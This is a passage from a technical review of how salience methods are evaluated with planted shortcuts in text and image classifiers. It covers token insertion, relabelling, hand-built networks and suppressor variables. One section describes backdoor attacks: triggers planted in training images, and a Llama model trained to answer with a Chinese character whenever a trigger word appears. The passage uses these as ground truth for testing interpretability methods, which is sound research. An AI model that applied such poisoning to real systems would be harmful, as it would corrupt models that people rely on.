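The missing check is therefore easy to run. One inserts a single token, "zeroa" or "onea", into each original test text, keeps the labels and measures accuracy. The result can also show how often the model follows a lone token. If the model follows it in a share $u$ of the texts and classifies the rest from their ordinary words with accuracy $a$, its overall accuracy will be $u/2 + (1-u)a$. With $a$ at 92.5%, an overall accuracy of 84% would mean that $u$ is about 20%.

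A trained network can classify images correctly without using half of the features its designers planted. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one with a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the edge, and the other with circles in similar places. The network classified both correctly. It still did so when shown only the edge shapes, but when shown only the central shapes it got one of the two right, which is chance. A dataset of two images is an extreme case, and this one had no equivalent of partial-shortcut examples, so the experiment shows that the problem is possible, not that it is common.

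### What the published scores suggest

The salience scores provide some evidence about whether the model relies on "contoken". If a model ignored it, a faithful method would put it in the top two only by chance, about 5% of the time on SST2 and less often on longer texts. A precision well above 0.5 therefore suggests that the model used both tokens.

For the LSTM, gradient norms scored 0.50 on SST2 and IMDB, as expected if the model ignored "contoken". But integrated gradients with an unknown-word baseline scored 0.88 on SST2, so it ranked both planted tokens in the top two for at least 76% of inputs. On Toxicity, LIME with token deletion scored 0.96, which means at least 92% of inputs. The LSTM evidently used "contoken" on those two datasets. On IMDB, the best score was 0.73, which guarantees only 46%. In the other reviews, either the method missed "contoken" or the model did not use it.

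BERT's results on Toxicity are the most ambiguous. The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient both scored 0.99 for the token in context, but the next best method, LIME, scored only 0.59. If BERT made little use of "contoken", the low-scoring methods would be the faithful ones. The two norms might then have ranked "contoken" highly only because new tokens can have unusually large gradients. But a precision of 0.59 means that LIME found both tokens in at least 18% of inputs, so "contoken" probably had some influence. Accuracy on partial-shortcut examples would show how much influence it had.

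### Does each planted token outweigh the ordinary words?

Even a model that uses both planted tokens may give more weight to an ordinary word. Suppose each planted token adds 1.5 to the score of the label that the shortcut indicates, and a strong word like "dull" adds 2 to the score for a negative review. Together the planted tokens add 3, so the model still predicts the correct label when a single strong word conflicts with the shortcut. But when the shortcut also indicates a negative review, "dull" contributes more than either planted token, so a faithful ranking would put it first and precision at 2 would be 0.5.

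The additional test sets in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label make it less likely that words like "dull" displaced planted tokens in the main test. If they had, precision should have risen on these additional sets, because a signed ranking puts such words near the bottom, but it hardly changed.

### The objection to earlier image benchmarks

In the planted-token test, the ordinary words are useless for predicting a synthetic label. Some earlier image benchmarks lacked this safeguard. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built the BAM benchmark by pasting cut-out objects into photographs of scenes. In one experiment they pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest and trained a network to name the scene. They also trained networks with dogs in more of the ten scene classes. They expected the network to rely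 more on the dog when dogs appeared in fewer classes, and a good salience method to give the dog more weight in those cases.

Zhou and colleagues object that bamboo is enough to identify a bamboo forest. A network could be just as accurate without using the dog. A method that highlighted the bamboo would then score lower even though it was right.

Yang and Kim checked whether the network used the dog. When they trained a network with dogs only in bamboo forests, its accuracy on that class was 97% with the dog and 78% without it. When they trained one with dogs in every class, accuracy was 95% with the dog and 93% without it. The first network therefore seems to have relied on the dog for some images, although it still recognised most bamboo forests without it. Zhou and colleagues add that a network may do worse on such images simply because they differ from its training data.

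Their objection has less force against another part of BAM, which compares two networks trained on the same pictures, one to classify the object and the other to classify the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the object gives no information about the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A salience method should clearly give the object more weight in the object network than in the scene network, but Yang and Kim do not claim to know how much weight it should get in either.

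Zhou and colleagues tested their objection on another dataset, in which Adebayo and colleagues had given dogs and birds different backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues found that a network could classify the pictures from the background alone, and took the background to be the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data. It was highly accurate when given the backgrounds alone, the animals alone or both together, so high accuracy on a planted cue does not show that a network ignores everything else.

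### Random relabelling

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is to make the original features less informative. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. They then alter the image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A network that ignores the alteration can have an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

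The limit is 70% with $r = 0.7$ and 50% with $r = 0.5$, at which point the original image is useless. Flipping every label ($r = 0$) would not help, since the network could learn the reversed labels and still score 100%.

A network could beat this limit by luck on a small test set. If the test set has $N$ examples, the probability of an accuracy of $p$ or more without using the alteration is at most

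$$\sum_{j=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{j}(p^*)^j(1-p^*)^{N-j}$$

With 10 examples and a limit of 50%, the chance of getting at least 9 right is 11/1,024, or about 1%. With 200 examples, the chance of getting 95% right is about 1 in $10^{44}$.

The synthetic examples in the planted-token test are equivalent to relabelling with $r = 0.5$. Bastings and colleagues relabel only these examples, which make up a sixth of the mixed data, so their model also has to learn the original task. Zhou and colleagues relabel all the data, so at $r = 0.5$ their model has only the alteration to learn. This makes the ground truth cleaner but the model less realistic, since a real classifier that uses a shortcut usually uses genuine evidence as well.

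At intermediate values of $r$, some genuine evidence returns, so the correct division of credit depends on how credit is defined. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the alteration and the rest of the image, and the payoff is accuracy. For a network that is always right, the alteration's share of the credit must be at least $1.5 - r$. At $r = 0.8$, for example, the alteration raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if it joins first, but only from 80% to 100% if it joins second. Its average contribution is 35 of the 50 points to be shared, or 70%.

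### When the cue is something missing

A network can also base a prediction on the absence of a cue. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. The network might use only the top edge and predict "negative" when there is no watermark there. A faithful salience map for a negative image would then highlight the empty top edge, and a test that counts only the bottom watermark as correct would mark the map as wrong.

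Zhou and colleagues therefore count a region as correct if an alteration for any class could have changed it. In this example, both edges count for every image. Zhou and colleagues point out that BAM and the dog-and-bird benchmark often counted only the region altered for the class in question.

Salience methods for text cannot highlight a missing word, so it is harder to detect when a model relies on a token's absence. The single-token shortcut mostly avoids this problem, because a model has to recognise both "zeroa" and "onea" to do well on both the original task and the synthetic test set. A model that learned only "zeroa" and treated its absence as a sign of label 1 would do badly on the original task, since most texts in the mixed data have no planted token and can have either label. A model that used the ordinary words whenever "zeroa" was missing would get about half of the "onea"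 texts wrong and score about 75% on the synthetic test set.

### What Zhou and colleagues found

For their main image experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species, with labels assigned at random. In each case they altered only the positive images, by adding a watermark, blurring the edges, dimming the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe or adding noise to a stripe. They analysed the 70% of networks that were over 95% accurate. Their score was the share of total salience, in absolute value, that fell inside the region the alteration could affect:

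$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Nearly all the salience should fall in this region, because nothing outside it predicted the label. SHAP did best, averaging 69%. But the regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. SHAP was therefore only about halfway between chance and a perfect score. The networks' errors cannot explain the shortfall, since they affected at most 5% of the predictions.

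The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network responds to a watermark and predicts "negative" by default when there is none. Methods like LIME can also hide an existing watermark more easily than they can add a missing one. SHAP did better with larger watermarks, which limits its practical value because developers most need help with artifacts they would not notice themselves.

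They ran a similar test on 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifier was an LSTM with attention, a mechanism that gives each position in the text a weight when the network combines the positions. Some researchers treat those weights as an explanation. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

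The result varied somewhat with retraining. Over 11 runs, the articles got 10.3% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. In a variant where only the articles in the first half of each review depended on the label, those articles got 15.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. In one run they got almost all the attention, but not after Zhou and colleagues retrained the model.

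The classifier may have used the articles despite these low figures. An LSTM combines each word with its neighbours before the attention step, so the network could get an article's information from the LSTM's output at a nearby word. The attention weights are still a poor guide for a developer, who would look at the highlighted words and miss the articles.

The beer reviews raise the same question as the two-token shortcuts. All the relevant articles in a review carry the same information, so the classifier needs only one of them, and high accuracy proves only that it used at least one. The Attr% score allows for this, because a method that put all its salience on one article would still get 100%. Precision at k does not allow for it, so it matters whether the model uses both planted tokens.

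### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor attack can show more directly that a cue controls the prediction. The attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same false label. The network learns to give that label to any image with the trigger while still classifying ordinary images correctly.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used triggers as ground truth to test seven salience methods. They trained 36 backdoored networks on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In one example, a yellow square makes the network classify a picture of a harvester as a tench, a fish. The salience map for that prediction highlights some hay instead of the square.

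Lin and colleagues drew a box around the most salient area and measured its overlap with the trigger. They also restored the original image's pixels inside the box and counted how often the correct label returned. The two measures can differ a lot. When the trigger was a 20-by-20-pixel patch in the corner and the network was VGG-16, a method that blanks out groups of pixels scored only 0.42 on overlap, but restoring the pixels in its boxes brought back the correct label 94% of the time. Only one of the seven methods could uncover a whole trigger.

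The advantage of this approach is that the same photograph gets one label with the trigger and another without it, so the trigger must have made the difference, even though the rest of the image points strongly to another class. But the network might react to only one corner of the yellow square, so some of the trigger's pixels may not matter. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, also object that the earlier work does not guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change.

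Yang and colleagues' own benchmark, BackX, blends a faint watermark into the training images, so it overlaps many different backgrounds. This should teach the network to respond to the watermark and not to some combination of the watermark and the scene. The attack succeeded on up to 100% of images. To score a salience method, they restore the pixels it ranks highest and check whether the score for the false label falls and whether the score for the true label recovers. Checking both scores guards against rewarding methods that merely find pixels whose replacement confuses the network. They also measure the share of the trigger that a method finds. When the number of selected pixels equals the size of the trigger, this share equals precision at k.

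A partly restored image may contain fragments of the trigger, which were not in the network's training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the effect to be small. The text version of the test could avoid the problem. Deleting "contoken" from a synthetic text leaves "zeroa" without its partner, and the partial-shortcut examples used in training already include such texts. If the shortcut contradicts the ordinary words, the deletion should return the prediction to the original label. This restoration test would also provide the missing accuracy check.

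The network in a backdoor test is fairly realistic, since it is an ordinary one trained on ordinary photographs. The cue is less realistic, because a trigger is designed to override all other evidence, whereas a natural shortcut often agrees with the genuine evidence and may only decide close cases. A method that finds triggers might therefore still miss weaker cues.

### Networks built by hand

The most certain way to know what a network uses is to set its weights oneself. Zhang and colleagues did this after their experiment with the rectangles and circles, because they concluded that designing the data is not enough. Their network counts the pixels of several target colours in an image and names the most common one. It recognises a colour with three units, each of which outputs 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value matches the target and 0 otherwise. It combines them as

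$$C = \max(0,\; I_R + I_G + I_B - 2)$$

Three matches give 1, and two or fewer give 0. The later layers add up the results, so every pixel in a target colour affects the output by the same amount. The planted-token test has no such guarantee for two-token shortcuts.

Knowing the correct answer also helped explain why methods failed. Integrated gradients failed the test with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the actual background, a very dark grey. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong.

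Zhang and colleagues also used the network to test deletion-style evaluations. They added units that disturb the output whenever an unfamiliar colour appears, to imitate a trained network's erratic response to unusual inputs. They then compared each evaluation's ranking of the salience methods with the ranking based on the known answer. The extra units lowered the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.02 for a test that inserts pixels in order of importance, and from 0.61 to 0.47 for a test that deletes pixels.

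The drawback is that nobody uses networks like this. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs 17 layers and about 675,000 weights to make it more realistic, but they acknowledge that it does not fully behave like a trained network. They also did not build a transformer or work with text.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by pairing hand-built networks with trained ones that learned the same rule. The table shows the average squared error of the salience scores for three rules, where lower is better.

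| Rule | Network | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs must be true | Hand-built | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.064 |
| All inputs must be true | Trained | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| One input can cancel another | Hand-built | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| One input can cancel another | Trained | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.253 |
| A value of zero has a meaning | Hand-built | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 |
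| A value of zero has a meaning | Trained | 0.345 | 0.953 | 0.247 |

For the cancelling rule, the gradient-based methods did worse on the hand-built network. Lee and colleagues explain that cancellation in that network pushes a unit to zero, which also makes its gradient zero, so neither input gets any credit. They suspect that a trained network spreads the rule over many units and so loses less of the signal. A hand-built test can therefore penalise a method for how the test's designer wrote the rule. But on trained networks, a method's apparent error may mean only that the network did not learn the rule exactly.

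Knowing a network fully also doesn't settle what the correct scores are. The example for the rule where zero has a meaning is a heart rate of zero, which a medical model should certainly take into account. Lee and colleagues argue that a salience method should ideally give such an input a non-zero score, but they define the correct score as the change in output when the input is set to zero. An input that is already zero therefore gets a correct score of zero, however much it matters.

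For text, Lee and colleagues again planted a shortcut. They trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Both versions did this every time. One still solved about 50% of school mathematics problems, roughly as many as the original model. They trained the other more aggressively, and its score fell to 8%.

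The salience scores for the two versions were very different. A method that removes one part of the prompt at a time assigned about 8% of the importance to the trigger word in the first version and 100% in the second. LIME assigned it about 2% and 37%, and integrated gradients about −1% and 4%. Perfect accuracy does not guarantee that the two models used the trigger in the same way. The low scores for the first version may mean that the methods failed, or that the model's response also depended on the rest of the prompt, and we cannot tell which from the accuracy figures.

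## What a good score says about faithfulness

Even if the model relies on every planted token, a method that ranks those tokens first may have found them for the wrong reason, or may be wrong about the rest of the text. How well its score measures faithfulness also depends on how "important" is defined.

### Three meanings of importance

Gradient norms measure sensitivity; gradient times input and integrated gradients estimate contribution; and LIME estimates the effect of removal. Bastings and colleagues accept that methods that define importance differently will rank features differently. They object that people present most of these methods as ways to find the features most relevant to a prediction, whichever definition the method uses.

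One might expect all the definitions to agree on a token that decides the label by itself. A small invented model shows that they need not. Its score is

$$f(u, v) = 5\min(u, 1) + 0.5v$$

where $u$ stands for a planted token and $v$ for an ordinary word. In this text $u = 2$ and $v = 1$, and a missing word counts as 0.

| Measure | Planted token | Ordinary word |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
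| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, from zero | 5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in score after removal | 5 | 0.5 |

The planted token supplies 5 of the 5.5 points, but its term levels off at $u = 1$, so a small change to $u$ has no effect. The gradient measures sensitivity correctly, but its precision at 1 is 0.

The test favours methods that find the tokens whose removal would most change the model's output, which is what a developer looking for shortcuts needs. A method with a low score may still correctly compute the quantity it is designed to measure. A gradient method can score well only if the model's output has not levelled off around the planted token, which may vary between networks.

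### Faithfulness as predicting interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness by what the scores predict. An intervention is a change to the input or to the model's internal values. Scores are faithful for a given set of interventions if they predict the effect of each one closely enough:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

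Here $\Delta \ell$ is the measured change in the logit, $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change the scores imply, and $\xi$ is the tolerance. A second condition is that training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs, which addresses the problem deletion tests have with unfamiliar texts.

The planted-token test is likely to meet the second condition, because deleting a planted token leaves a kind of text the model was trained on.

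But the test checks very little of the first condition. Precision at k and mean rank depend only on where the planted tokens fall in the ranking. If a 20-token text has one planted token and the method ranks it first, the precision is 1 whatever the order of the other 19. The L2 norm cannot meet the first condition as it stands, because it has no sign. Its average precision of 0.98 on BERT shows only that it finds the tokens that matter most.

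Scores that correctly predict the effects of some interventions can also be wrong about others. Suppose "zeroa" and "contoken" together add 6 to the logit and neither adds anything alone. Removing either one lowers the logit by 6, and so does removing both. Scores of 6 and 6 predict each single removal exactly, but adding them predicts a drop of 12 for the pair. Madsen and colleagues score each input token by the change in the logit when a mask replaces it, in a language model they trained on masked text. These scores are exact for single removals by definition, but adding them could produce the same error for pairs.

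Planted-token tests use only insertions, and success with insertions may not carry over to other changes either. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored internal features of GPT-2, a small language model, instead of tokens. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the features whose activity had changed, with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only opinion word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, about chance.

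Another experiment altered 116 features one at a time and measured how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between them. Their correlations with the size of the measured shifts were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction were close to zero. Some of this mismatch may arise because the methods explained a small classifier trained on the features, while the shifts were measured in GPT-2 itself. Still, agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is faithful.

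### Suppressor variables

The definitions differ most clearly for suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions although they have no statistical relationship with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient's sex, when a disease is equally common in men and women but the normal level of a marker for it differs between them.

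In an invented example, the normal level is 10 in men and 14 in women, and the disease adds 3. No single cut-off separates the sick from the healthy, because a sick man has 13 and a healthy woman has 14. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex is always right. Changing the sex entry shifts its result by 4, more than the disease does, even though sex by itself does not predict who is ill.

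Film reviews could contain suppressors too. "4 out of 5" is favourable and "4 out of 10" is not. If good and bad reviews use both scales equally often, the "5" or "10" doesn't predict the label by itself, but a model needs it to interpret the "4".

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do in a case with two features. The first feature is the label (1 or −1) plus noise. The second is only noise, which has a correlation of $c$ with the noise in the first. If the two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

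$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

For $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the ratio is about −1.01, so the suppressor gets slightly more weight than the only feature that carries information about the label. With other values it can get more than twice as much. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor credit. Deletion tests do too, since removing it makes the predictions worse. The Pattern method gives it none, because it scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is zero for the suppressor.

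Methods that credit the suppressor are faithful in the usual sense, because the model does use the suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods are still unfit for most of the purposes people have in mind. Readers take a high score to mean that the feature is related to the label. But a hiring model with a high score for sex, for instance, might be using sex to discriminate or to remove the influence of sex from other features.

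They also doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning. In one example, the first feature is the label minus the second feature, so the best model adds the two features to recover the label. Editing the second feature alone in the input changes the output, but if the second feature changes in the world, the first changes with it and the output stays the same. Whether the model "uses" the second feature depends on which change is meant, so it makes sense to state the interventions, as Madsen and colleagues do.

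Haufe and colleagues want a method to credit a feature only if it is associated with the label, which conflicts with the planted-token test. In SST2 and IMDB, "contoken" should appear about equally often with each label, so it deserves no credit by their criterion, but Bastings and colleagues count it as half of the correct answer. A method that followed the criterion perfectly would score about 0.5 on the token-in-context shortcut. High precision on that shortcut is therefore evidence that a method reports what the model uses, but not that each reported token predicts the label.

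### False alarms

Precision at k and mean rank measure how well a method finds the shortcut in models that have learned it. A method that put "zeroa" first for every model, including models that ignore it, would get a perfect score, but it would be useless in practice because it couldn't show which models use the shortcut. If 10 of 100 classifiers have a certain shortcut, and a method flags all 10 and half of the other 90, only 10 of its 55 alarms are correct.

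Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured false alarms on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the cue's class. They classed a model as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

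They then gave images containing the cue to both kinds of model, and compared each salience map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. They measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, and they regard 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

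| Images | Method | Reliant model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
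| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient matched the ideal map better when the model did not rely on the tag. Guided backpropagation had the best score in every model that relied on the shortcut, so a test that counted only hits would have ranked it first. It also gave the strongest false alarms on all three datasets.

The absolute values are hard to interpret. In a simple example from *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) found that replacing ideal maps with pure noise lowered the similarity for known cues only from 1.000 to 0.965. Comparing the two columns is still informative because both use the same ideal maps.

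### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Every input in the synthetic test set contains the whole shortcut, and the researchers know which tokens to look for. A developer has neither advantage. A developer who reads 20 random explanations has a 97% chance of seeing a cue at least once if it occurs in one text in six, as in the mixed data, but an 18% chance if it occurs in one text in 100.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared the maps of reliant and clean models on images without the cue. If the maps look alike, nobody can use them to detect the reliance. For the tag, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 with the other methods. The researchers count the second range as weak similarity, so the maps from those methods did differ. But a developer who has only the reliant model cannot see the difference, and nothing in it points to the tag, which isn't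 in the images.

The blurred background was hard to find even when it was present. In the models that relied on it, similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35. A blur has no outline to highlight, and a person who saw the background light up might not think of blur as the reason.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group knew which cues might be a problem and the other did not. For classifiers that relied on a cue, the median answer in both groups was 4 without any explanation and 3 with salience maps, which is still not a rejection. The only median below 3 was a 2, from participants who knew about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user names.

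Cardozo and colleagues give a partial reply. They asked whether the maps contain information about an unknown cue, even if people cannot see it. For each cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models on pictures of simple shapes. They then used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it. The classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 30 of each kind is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance.

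The idea comes from information theory. An ideal classifier's loss, in bits, would be 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. The divergence is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of the ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

Maps from integrated gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one dataset and 0.99 to 1.00 on a second. On the second dataset, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would reveal the shortcut.

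So the maps can contain the information, but a developer would struggle to use it. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had labelled as reliant on one particular cue or clean of it. A developer with one model and no suspected cue has no such collection, and would still not know what the cue was if the classifier labelled the model "reliant".

### Ranking words by rarity

Planted tokens never occur in the source data, so they could be found without using the model, by ranking the tokens of each text from rarest to most common in that data. In "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", the two planted tokens have a count of zero and would come first. Apart from ties with other words missing from the source data, this ranking would have a precision of 1 and the best possible mean rank on all nine test sets, and would beat the L2 norm on BERT.

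The counts must come from the source data, because planted tokens are common in the mixed data. For example, 60,000 source texts would be mixed with 12,000 synthetic ones, and about 6,000 of the synthetic texts would contain "zeroa" under the single-token rule, or about one in twelve of all the mixed texts.

No salience method counts words, but the L2 norm may favour new tokens on BERT if their embeddings are unusually short, because layer normalisation can give a token with a short embedding a large gradient. On the LSTM, the L2 norm often missed one of the planted tokens even though they were just as new. That doesn't rule out the effect on BERT, because the LSTM has no layer normalisation.

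Comparison with a random ranking, the baseline in the original experiment, cannot show whether the planted tokens rank highly because the model learned a rule about them or only because it saw them in training. A better control would be a model that had seen the same tokens equally often without learning a rule about them. One could train it by inserting the tokens as before and drawing the labels of those texts at random, independently of the tokens.

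However, if texts containing "zeroa" get random labels, the model learns to ignore their ordinary words, because its best prediction for such a text is 50%. Removing "zeroa" would then restore the influence of "charming" and "fun", so a faithful method might correctly rank "zeroa" first. If each text keeps its original label instead, "zeroa" carries no information about the label or about whether the other words matter, so training doesn't push the model to respond to it. The table compares the options for a 20-token text with one planted token.

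| Training data | What the model can learn about "zeroa" | Precision of a faithful method | Precision of the rarity ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed data | It means label 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same tokens, random labels | The other words no longer count | Unclear | 1 |
| Same tokens, original labels | Nothing | About 0.05 | 1 |
| Source data only | Nothing, as it never appears | Unclear | 1 |

The last row is the control model that Bastings and colleagues already had. Their main results give its accuracy on the synthetic test set but no salience scores. Those scores would be hard to interpret anyway, because they would depend on an untrained embedding. Scores on the original-labels control would be simple to interpret. If the L2 norm scored 0.99 on the mixed-data model and 0.05 on this control, newness could not explain its success, but if it scored 0.9 on both, newness would explain most of it.

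Eshuijs and colleagues came close to this control when they compared planted names with random names inside the same model. *Feature salience* (2026) reports almost exactly this experiment for images, using classifiers trained to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: a watermark tied to the label, a watermark unrelated to the label, and no watermark. When five salience methods, including integrated gradients, were applied to test images with the watermark, it was the most prominent thing in the maps under all three conditions.

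The same study included a Laplace filter, a counterpart of the rarity ranking that highlights edges without using a model. Haufe and colleagues note that salience maps often resemble the output of such filters. Planted tokens lack the sharp edges of a watermark, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to text. But it shows that a method can highlight a planted cue whether or not the model relies on it.

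### Tokens without the rule

Even a faithful ranking shows only which tokens matter, not the rule that combines them. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that salience scores reveal neither the model's logic nor the interactions between features. A perfect method highlights "zeroa" and "onea" in "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which has label 0. The developer might conclude that "zeroa" means label 0, that both words together mean label 0, or that their order matters.

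If the same two words are highlighted in a second text, where "onea" comes first and the label is 1, their presence alone cannot determine the label, but many rules still fit. A text can contain neither token, only "zeroa", only "onea", or both in either order. If a rule can assign each of these five cases to label 0, to label 1 or to whatever the ordinary words suggest, there are $3^5 = 243$ possible rules. The synthetic test set shows how the model handles the two cases with both tokens, and the original test set shows how it handles the case with neither. That leaves nine rules, including "the first planted token decides" and "both tokens must be present". To choose between them, the developer has to try texts with only one of the two tokens.

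Some newer methods score pairs of tokens. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, take any salience method and measure how much each token changes another token's score. If $\phi_i(S)$ is the score of token $i$ when only the tokens in $S$ are visible, and the text has $d$ tokens, the influence of token $j$ on token $i$ is

$$\varphi_{j \to i} = \sum_{S} \frac{\phi_i(S \cup \{i, j\}) - \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{|S|}}$$

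The sum runs over all sets of the remaining tokens. The token's own effect is its score when every other token is hidden. This effect plus the influences of all the other tokens equals the token's original score.

The table applies this to two invented models and a text that contains only "zeroa" and "contoken". The original scores are Shapley values.

| Model | Output with one token | Output with both | Score of each token | Own effect | Influence of the other token |
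|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the tokens up | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Needs both tokens | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The ordinary scores are the same for both models, but the pair scores differ. Baniecki and colleagues illustrate this with a small transformer that adds integers. A minus sign should have no effect without the number that follows it, and most of that number's score comes from its interaction with the minus sign.

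The planted-token test could easily cover such methods by checking whether the planted pair ranks first, rather than the individual planted tokens. With 20-token texts, a random ranking would put the planted pair first about once in 190 texts.

Pair scores would still not show whether the model had learned the order in the ordered-pair rule, because they come from hiding tokens, which never puts "onea" before "zeroa". The arrow in $\varphi_{j \to i}$ shows which token influences the other's score, not which comes first in the text. A model that needs both tokens in a certain order would get the same pair scores on this text as one that needs them in any order. The developer can tell them apart by swapping the two words and running the model again.

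## Do the results carry over to natural shortcuts and larger models?

The shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues planted in BERT and the LSTM differ from natural ones in at least four ways.

| | Planted shortcut | Natural shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Invented for the test | Ordinary words, names and numbers |
| Reliability | Always predicts the label | Often imperfect (such as negation in SNLI) |
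| Frequency | One sixth of the training texts | From about one text in eight (ratings in IMDB) to very rare |
| Form | One or two exact tokens | Sometimes a whole category of words, or a style |

Any of these differences could make a natural shortcut harder for a salience method to find. They can also make the right answer less certain, because a model may rely on a rare or imperfect cue in only some inputs.

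### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues changed the first three properties with ActorCorr, a version of IMDB in which the planted cues are the names of real actors. A program replaces the names in each review with placeholders, so any actor can go into any review. The researchers kept two sentences from each review. In the training data, one actor appears only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily, such as Morgan Freeman (positive) and Adam Sandler (negative). The classifier was GPT-2, which reads the review in a prompt and answers with label A or B.

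They then put each actor's name into about 10,000 test reviews. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy when each name was in 0.3% of the training reviews, averaged over four pairs of actors. A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average.

| Test reviews | Original name | "Positive" actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

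Eshuijs and colleagues give the frequency of these names inconsistently, as 0.03% (72 reviews) in one place and 0.01 (24 reviews) in another. The training set has 24,862 reviews, so the correct figures are 0.3% and 0.1%. Each token of the single-token shortcut was in about 8% of the mixed data, almost 30 times as often as the names.

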